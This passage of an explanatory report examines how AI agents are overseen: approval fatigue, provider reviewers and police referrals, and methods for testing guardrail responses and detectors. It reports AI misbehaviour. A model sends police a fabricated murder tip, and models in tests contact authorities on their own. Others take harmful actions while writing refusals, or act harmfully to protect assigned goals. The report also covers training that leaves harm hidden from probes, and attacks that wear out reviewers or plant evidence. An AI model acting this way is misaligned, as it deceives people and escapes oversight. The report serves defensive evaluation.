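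People did better in a preregistered experiment (one whose analysis the researchers fix in advance), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who decided on each action as it came up approved 40.3 percent of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done (96 of 238). Another group wrote their own permission rules first, and the system asked them only about actions their rules left open. They approved 66.8 percent of the overreaching actions they saw. That comparison was exploratory and isn't quite fair, because each person's rules determined which actions reached them. But the rules didn't block enough other overreach to make up for those approvals. Among the first 94 participants in the analysis, the group with rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group without them.

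If attention runs out, asking more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model of reviewer fatigue, without testing any people. Hyrax's figures show how it could happen. Suppose an agent's work for the day includes ten dangerous actions:

- A selective guardrail sends the user 50 prompts, which include eight of the ten. The user catches 17 percent of those, or 1.4 on average.
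- A cautious guardrail sends 500 prompts, which include all ten, spread evenly. The user sees one among the first 50 and catches it 17 percent of the time, then catches 5 percent of the other nine. That comes to 0.6 on average.

The cautious guardrail prompts a person ten times as often but stops fewer than half as many dangerous actions. Neither result is good enough to rely on a person as the only safeguard.

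The wording of the prompts is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave a command but not its effect on the user's files. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. These are all reports of failures, so they can't show how often review works.

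*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. It also warns developers that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. In the migration, the owner would probably approve "Run clean_addresses.py?" quickly, but "Send 1,000 customers' addresses to an outside website? You can't undo this" would give them a reason to stop and think.

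Claude Code users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. Users may reject a plan because it is badly designed rather than dangerous, but a plan at least shows what the steps are for. The owner would use their attention better by approving the migration plan once, and then answering a prompt only when the agent departs from it, than by answering 40 prompts for 40 batches.

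Attackers can exploit fatigue too. The Singapore Consensus describes Google DeepMind's work on attacks that wear a reviewer down with requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. The person approving an action should therefore see the action itself, not only the agent's description of it.

### What a provider's reviewers do

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest public account of a provider's review. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then review it in light of the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. Banned users can appeal. If the investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

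For self-harm, OpenAI relies first on helplines and on people the user knows. In May 2026 it began to offer adults an optional feature, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes. It works like this:

1. The user names one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. If automated monitoring later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests how to start.
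3. A small team of trained reviewers reads the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The message contains no quotes or transcript.

A false alarm here leads to an awkward phone call from a friend, which is far less harmful than a visit from the police. The warning in step 2 keeps the call from surprising the user, but it may make some people less willing to talk openly. The feature doesn't help users who never set it up, and they may include the most isolated.

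OpenAI has a separate arrangement for teenagers. Parents who link their account to their child's can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its reviewers find signs of acute distress. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company extended these notices to cover teenagers who break its rules on violence.

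### The shooting that changed OpenAI's policy

OpenAI used to tell the public only that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Futurism reported at the time that critics asked how OpenAI would know where a user was, and how it would stop someone from making threats while impersonating another person to get armed police to raid that person's home.

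The policy then failed in the opposite direction. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Van Dort writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but decided the case didn't meet its criteria for a police report. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

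Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that the person got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would report credible threats even when the user doesn't name a target or a time. It now says it "notifies" the police of imminent and credible risks, whereas before it said it might.

That same month, OpenAI said it would have referred the messages to the police under changes it had already made, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). This is probably true, but it is easy to write a rule that catches a known case. It is harder to establish how many harmless people OpenAI would report under the same rule. We also can't be sure that a report in June would have prevented an attack eight months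 later.

OpenAI made over 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without knowing the outcomes, nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how often its reviewers are right. The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing error rates.

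OpenAI is also adding measures that don't involve contacting the police. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026). When a user seeks sexual material involving children, ChatGPT now shows a warning, directs the user to specialised support and suspends the account for 24 hours.

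### What the police receive

Anthropic reported two users to the police within six weeks in 2026, and *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the cases. In one, a man told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, more than three and a half days later. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police hadn't arrested him.

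In late September, a woman in Florida wrote that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, and its reviewers reported them. Deputies arrested her, and prosecutors filed a felony charge on September 30, four days after the first message. Constantin (2026) reports in *'You are never truly anonymous'* that she later said she used AI like a diary.

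Both reports are easy to defend, since a reviewer can't tell a joke from a plan when someone claims to have a gun and names a target. Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies describe what it may disclose but not who decides, how fast, or at what threshold, though he doesn't argue that it should have stayed silent. OpenAI's criteria are vague too, but it has at least published the steps.

The police also need enough of the conversation to judge it for themselves. In San Francisco, Anthropic refused to show officers the messages and cited an internal policy, according to The American Prospect, which was critical of the company. In a Brazilian case that Rijo describes, OpenAI passed information to the FBI about a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer says the farmer is not guilty and that OpenAI handed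 over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

An investigator who reads only part of a conversation can badly misjudge it. "How would I get past the guards?" means one thing after a request for help with a novel and another after a request for a building's floor plan, and the model's replies may show which the user meant. Sending more text exposes more of the user's private life, so the best rule is probably to send both sides of the relevant exchange in full and leave out everything unrelated.

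### Should a model contact outsiders itself?

In all of these cases, a person decided to make the report. But an article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes tests in which Anthropic's models themselves tried to contact the police when asked to do something that might be illegal. Other researchers reproduced this behavior with other companies' models. When the article appeared, its author knew of no case outside research.

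There is a serious argument for letting the model contact the authorities itself. Suppose an agent at a care home finds that the manager has been altering medication records to hide overdoses. The manager is both the user and the operator, so a confirmation request or an alert would go to the wrongdoer. The provider's reviewers might take days, and an operator running an open-weight model has no provider to review the case. A human bookkeeper who found the same records could call the authorities, and most people would think they should.

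But an agent usually knows much less than the bookkeeper. It may see only one folder and can't go and ask a nurse. The records might come from a training exercise, a novel or a safety test. Even a small error rate would produce many errors across millions of tasks. If 16 percent of its alarms were true, as in the earlier example, reporting would do more good than harm only if a true report prevented more than 5.25 times the harm that a false one caused (0.84/0.16). If a review first raised the share of true cases to 63 percent, that threshold would fall to about 0.6 times.

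Planted evidence makes this worse, because an attacker can choose who gets accused. A forged email in a shared folder could lead an agent to report an innocent colleague, much as the landlord's altered notice misled an agent about where to send the rent. Planting the email would take less nerve than making a false call to the police, since the attacker never has to speak to anyone. The agent might also attach private files as proof, and nobody could take them back.

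A model has already sent the police a false tip, though not as a whistleblower. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description", but the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

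The website marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, nearly twelve weeks later. The police called the delay unacceptable. Stan (2026) adds in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the company's agents had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US government form. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

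The incident is weak evidence about how well a model would judge real wrongdoing, because the model involved wasn't trying to report any. It does show that a list of forbidden actions can easily leave out the one that matters. It also suggests that if models sent many false tips, the police would filter out tips from models, including the true ones.

For now, it is better to give the model a way to report to a person with the authority to act, and to block every other route to outsiders. The care-home agent could refuse to alter any records, tell the manager that it won't help, and send the case to the provider's reviewers. The reviewers could check where the files came from and who had edited them before calling anyone. This is slower, and it fails if the reviewers misjudge the case, as OpenAI's may have done in June 2025. But if the householder is struggling to breathe and asks the agent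 to call an ambulance, the agent should call at once, because it is acting on a user's request.

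## Testing the response as well as the detector

A useful test of how a system should respond to detected harm keeps the detector's alarms the same and changes only the response. Whether the system halts, redirects the answer or refers it to a person, it misses the same harmful answers and interrupts the same innocent users. The detector's accuracy therefore doesn't determine which response should follow an alarm.

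### The same alarm with different responses

The choice of response can matter a great deal. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested six responses on an AI-controlled robot arm, all with the same alarm threshold. Over the first 324 pairs of runs, a trained correction system raised the robot's success rate by 12.7 percentage points, and a simple scripted retreat raised it by 17.9. Pausing the arm changed it by less than two points. A planner with privileged information lowered it by about 15, but the researchers didn't save the paired data for that condition and treat the figure as showing only the direction of the effect. The margins of error in the study's other comparisons were seven or eight points, so the retreat's lead over the trained system could be due to chance. No one could have predicted these effects from the alarm's accuracy alone.

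The choice of response sometimes makes little difference. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared two ways for a language model to respond when the same detector flags harm. One steers the model's activations towards refusal, and the other returns a fixed refusal. Attacks succeeded equally often against both. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the system refused 46.3 percent of prompts with steering and 47.5 percent with the fixed refusal. The detector wrongly flagged 21 percent of the prompts, and the model refused 94 percent of those under steering. A developer working on such a system should improve the detector first.

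The same experiment shows that a test can miss the difference between two responses when it rarely triggers the detector. On XSTest, an easier set, the detector flagged almost no harmless prompts, so both systems refused 2 percent.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Detection delay | Tokens between the first harmful token and the moment the response takes effect |
| Leaked output | Harmful text that reached the reader before then, including text the system later deleted |
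| Harm in the final text | How much of the finished answer a malicious reader could use |
| Attack success | Share of harmful goals that an adaptive attacker achieves within a set number of attempts or a set budget |
| False alarms | Share of harmless answers that set off the alarm, and what each one costs the user |
| Recovery rate | Share of interrupted legitimate tasks that still reach completion |
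| State left behind | What an agent changed, left unfinished or set in motion |

Measuring detection delay requires someone to mark where the harm begins. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which presents a streaming detector, used human labels of the first unsafe token in 300 answers and found that two competing detectors often fired before any unsafe content appeared. An average delay can hide these early alarms because late ones offset them. If one alarm comes 40 tokens early and another 40 tokens late, the average delay is zero, even though the system cut off harmless text in one answer and let harmful text through in the other. Evaluations should therefore report early and late alarms separately.

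Timing results also depend on the reference point. *Predict, Don't React* uses 813 unsafe answers with labels on whole sentences and measures timing against the end of the labelled sentence, so an alarm on the last word of a 25-token instruction counts as on time. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), most unsafe answers in existing data sets turn harmful near the start, as they did in HaloGuard's original training data, so these sets barely test whether a detector avoids false alarms during a long harmless opening.

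Judges should score what the text contains rather than whether it counts as a refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that nine of 18 leading models sometimes complied in part with biology prompts that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. A yes-or-no measure can't detect partial compliance.

Attack success depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a 1.4 percent chance that the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra break within one attempt at chemical misuse. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. An attacker who learns from each response may do better, so FORK gave its attackers five tries and let them read the guardrail's messages.

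In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much it costs to find an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found such attacks for under $300 each against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This cost is a good measure for comparing responses, because a response that reveals less should mean the attacker has to pay for more attempts.

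The recovery rate should be calculated as a share of interrupted tasks, not of all tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 100 legitimate tasks and a guardrail interrupts 20 of them. If the agent finishes the other 80 and 12 of the interrupted ones, it completes 92 percent of its tasks, but its recovery rate is only 60 percent. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested a set of guardrails for coding agents. Reviewers counted 129 safety gains across 300 runs, but 55 runs lost legitimate work. The paper concludes that the main remaining challenge is to get agents to continue safely after a guardrail fires.

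*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) offers a usable checklist for the state an agent leaves behind. It covers unauthorised changes, duplicate entries, steps that ran without the steps they depend on, and faulty attempts to undo something. It also separates damage that existed before the recovery from damage the recovery caused, and counts effects that arrive after the task has ended. In the hardware shop's migration, the leak of 50 addresses came before the recovery, whereas a second copy of a customer's order would be damage the recovery caused.

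### A test that holds the alarm fixed

A developer could compare responses like this:

1. Collect alarms from real traffic and keep each answer up to the token where the alarm fired. People label each of these prefixes harmful or harmless, and mark where any harm begins.
2. Send every prefix to every response, starting at the same token. Include one condition in which the answer simply continues, to show how much harm there was to prevent.
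3. Add a placebo, such as a short pause after which the answer continues. An answer can come out differently the second time by chance, and the placebo shows how much of the change is due to that.
4. Let each answer or task run to its end, then send a follow-up message from the user.
5. Have judges score everything the user saw, without knowing which response produced it. For agents, a program also checks what actually changed.
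6. Run the complete system with live alarms, because each response affects what the model writes next and so whether the alarm fires again.

The harmless prefixes should be ones the detector has wrongly flagged, rather than ordinary harmless text, because those prefixes show how the response affects the people it will interrupt. If 16 percent of alarms are true, as in the earlier example, the developer needs about 2,500 alarms to find 400 harmful prefixes. Labelling all the alarms at three minutes each would take 125 hours.

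The prefixes should also come from the model under test. The partly trained Llama from the reset-token experiments rarely caught its own bad starts, so a test with text from another source would have made it look much better than it was.

The follow-up message in step 4 matters because a refusal can change how the model treats the next request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, had nine models refuse a large request and then asked for a smaller version of it. Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 65.8 percent of the time after refusing the larger one, compared with 29.3 percent when asked directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7 to 1.7 percent. These results show that a test should continue after the refusal, but not that a refusal helps someone get a weapon recipe. The requests asked for critical opinions about institutions,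 and no model became significantly more compliant on refused prompts from public benchmarks.

Jordan's scoring is also worth copying. Two judge models from companies other than the tested model's developer score each reply without being shown the experimental condition, and a reply counts as compliance only if both agree. For a safety test, a developer might instead have a person check any reply that either judge flags as harmful.

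The live run in step 6 can reveal problems that a detector's labels don't. *OSGuard* (2026) first tests whether a guardrail labels single actions correctly, then tests the same guardrail inside full tasks where the agent can revise a blocked action up to twice.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested agents in six regulated fields, keeping the detection rules the same and changing only the response. One mode only logged forbidden tool calls, while the other blocked them and removed personal data from tool results. The blocking mode reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but the agents attempted forbidden calls about as often as in the logging mode. The evaluation had to count both leaks and attempts to show that blocking reduced leaks but didn't stop the agents from trying.

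### How many trials are enough

Suppose a response fails on none of 40 harmful prefixes. If its true failure rate were r, the probability of that result would be (1 − r)⁴⁰. A standard 95 percent confidence interval leaves out any r that would make the probability lower than 2.5 percent. The upper limit is therefore:

r = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) ≈ 0.088

A perfect score on 40 trials still allows a true failure rate of up to about 9 percent. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the developer needs about 370 trials without a failure, and for 0.1 percent about 3,700.

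A comparison of two responses is more precise if both get the same prefixes. Suppose that, of 400 harmful prefixes, redirecting fails on 40 and halting on 20, and that both fail on 10. Redirecting alone then fails on b = 30, and halting alone on c = 10. The difference in failure rates is 5 percentage points, and with n = 400 its standard error is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √39 / 400 ≈ 0.016

The 95 percent interval runs from about 1.9 to 8.1 points, so halting is very probably the safer response. With a separate set of 400 prefixes for each response, the same failure rates would give a wider interval, from 1.4 to 8.6 points, and people would have to label twice as many prefixes.

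Repeating a test on the same prefixes adds much less information than testing new ones. Jordan found that most of the variation came from differences between items, so precision depended on the number of items rather than the number of repeats. If the correlation between repeats is 0.6, running 40 prefixes ten times each gives about as much information as 63 independent trials (400/(1 + 9 × 0.6)).

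None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the judges. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists such mistakes as a source of uncertainty, along with the choice of prompts and the variation in a model's answers. If a judge wrongly marks 1 percent of safe answers as harmful, a perfect response will appear to fail on about 4 of 400 prefixes. When failures are this rare, people need to read every apparent failure and a sample of the apparent successes.

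### A public index of refusals

Few buyers will run such a test, and the rest may rely on published scores. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on December 1. The Index combines versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA) with the company's own AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether models still refuse under common attacks. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

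The score is a mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, weighted toward refusals. Suppose refusals counted for two-thirds of an ordinary weighted average. A model that refused 95 percent of harmful requests and answered 70 percent of harmless ones would score 86.7, the same as a model that refused 85 percent and answered 90 percent. The second model would be far better for a homework service, but the first might be better for a chemical supplier, so a buyer should look at both rates.

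Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with any classifiers switched on, and runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This setup realistically reflects what a malicious user would face, but it compares complete systems with models alone.

The Index's launch article also separates refusals by a provider's API from refusals by the model. This matters when choosing a response, because the provider's classifier may be absent when a customer reaches the same model another way. In *RefusalBench*, refusal rates for 19 models ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent on identical biology prompts. Anthropic's API stood out, and because 99.8 percent of its strict refusals had the same policy reason code, *RefusalBench* attributes the effect to how users reach the models rather than to the models' weights.

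A refusal rate can't show what happens to a half-written answer. A system that refuses before the first word and one that stops after four steps of a recipe could both get credit for refusing.

### Recording which model answered

When a provider passes flagged requests to a fallback model, testers can easily attribute that model's answers to the model they requested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains how its evaluation software, Inspect, handles this for Claude. Inspect records the requested model, the model that answered, and how many fallbacks each test item involved. It also counts later turns that go straight to the fallback model because of an earlier refusal.

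Suppose the requested model answers 80 of 100 tasks and completes 72, while a fallback model gets the other 20 and completes 8. The product as a whole completed 80 percent of the tasks, but the requested model completed 90 percent of those it answered and the fallback completed 40 percent. These two rates aren't a fair comparison of the models, because the classifier determined which tasks went to the fallback. A fair comparison would run both models on all 100 tasks.

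If there is no fallback, the refusal is scored like any other output and typically gets zero, the same as a failed attempt. This is particularly misleading in a test of hacking ability, where the tester could conclude that a model can't do something when a classifier stopped it. Inspect has an option that reports each refusal as an error instead. By default, the first error ends the whole evaluation, so the tester also has to set Inspect to continue.

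Retries and fallbacks can also obscure false alarms. If Inspect is set to retry after a refusal, a task fails only when every retry is also refused, which hides alarms that fire only some of the time. When a fallback succeeds, Anthropic's API doesn't report which policy category led to the original refusal. A tester who wants false-alarm rates by category should switch off both.

### When answers and actions differ

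A model can look safe in a multiple-choice test and behave much worse when it has tools. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B dilemmas in which it had to do something harmful or give up its assigned goal. They put 94 of these into fictional scenarios and changed only how the model had to respond:

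| Form of the response | Harmful choice or action |
|---|---|
| Pick one of two labels | 37.5% |
| Describe the next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Make a tool call | 73.8% |

The rate nearly doubled between the forced choice and the tool call. But the study covers only one model, and in a simpler test, where the model chose an option and then acted, its choice still predicted its action. It took the harmful action about 98 percent of the time after a harmful choice and about 3 percent after a refusal. The change in the form of the question seems to matter more than any tendency to abandon a choice already made.

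The researchers also found that a low rate of harm can be misleading. When the model had to find the relevant facts in a simulated mailbox, only 2.8 percent of runs ended in harm, but 84 percent never reached a decision. About 17 percent of the runs that reached a decision were harmful. A test of responses shouldn't count an agent that gets lost after an interruption as one that safely declined.

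Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, paired requests in ordinary chat with similar requests where tools were available. Across five models, 10 to 52 percent of the harmful requests a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the version with tools. Those versions also mentioned the tools by name, so the wording may explain part of the gap. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe, so the low rate doesn't show that it was especially careful.

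A model can refuse in writing and take the harmful action in the same turn. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6 percent of models' harmful tool calls came with a written refusal. If the migration agent wrote that it wouldn't share customer data while uploading the next batch, a judge who read only the text would record a success.

### A comparison with unsupported results

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, June 2026) directly compared a probe that halts the answer with several methods that steer the model's activations. In November, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported. The rest of the paper is unchanged, so the abstract still presents those results.

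The paper argues on theoretical grounds that a defence that acts only when activations look different from harmless ones can't stop an attack whose activations look harmless. According to the note, this argument still stands. It is almost true by definition, and it doesn't establish how easily an attacker can produce such activations. The paper relied on the experiments to argue that supplying the start of an answer produces them.

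Developers can guard against some errors of this kind by running the scoring code on answers whose correct labels they already know. They can also include a response designed to fail. If it scores well, the test is faulty. Saving every raw answer lets other people rescore the results.

### Training against the alarm

If a developer with a good detector penalises a model whenever the detector flags its output, the model can avoid the penalty by writing harmful text less often or by writing harmful text that the detector misses. The developer can't tell which happened from the number of flags alone. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers on a test and the detector flags 95. After training, it flags 10. The model may now give only about 10 harmful answers, or it may still give 100, of which the detector misses 90.

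*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) summarises experiments showing that training a model can make a probe unreliable. When researchers trained models against probes that score each token separately, the probes became highly vulnerable, although some probes that combine evidence across tokens remained robust. In another experiment, a probe failed after reinforcement learning even though the training had never used its score. Developers therefore need to recheck a probe after any substantial training, including training in backtracking or safe completion.

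In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of a model to give hostile replies to questions about weight. One learned only the replies, and the other also learned to justify them as protecting the user. The two versions were hostile about equally often. A probe for dangerous intent flagged the first at least 96 percent of the time, but flagged the second only about as often as it flagged the original, harmless model. Haralambiev suggests that such probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does, and that the justifications removed this conflict. However, the probe was a poor detector to begin with, since it flagged even the harmless model up to 83 percent of the time, depending on the layer.

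Training on the behaviour itself is more promising. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* reports that training three models to refuse in plain text lowered the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call by 20 to 62 percentage points, even though the training data contained no tool calls. A fourth, smaller model also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of legitimate calls fell to 80.7 percent.

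A developer who uses an alarm in training should keep a second detector out of training and have people label a sample of answers from before and after training. The sample should include answers that raised no alarm, since any hidden harm would be in those. If alarms become rarer but people find as much harm as before, the training has only made the model harder to monitor, and the developer should go back to the earlier version.
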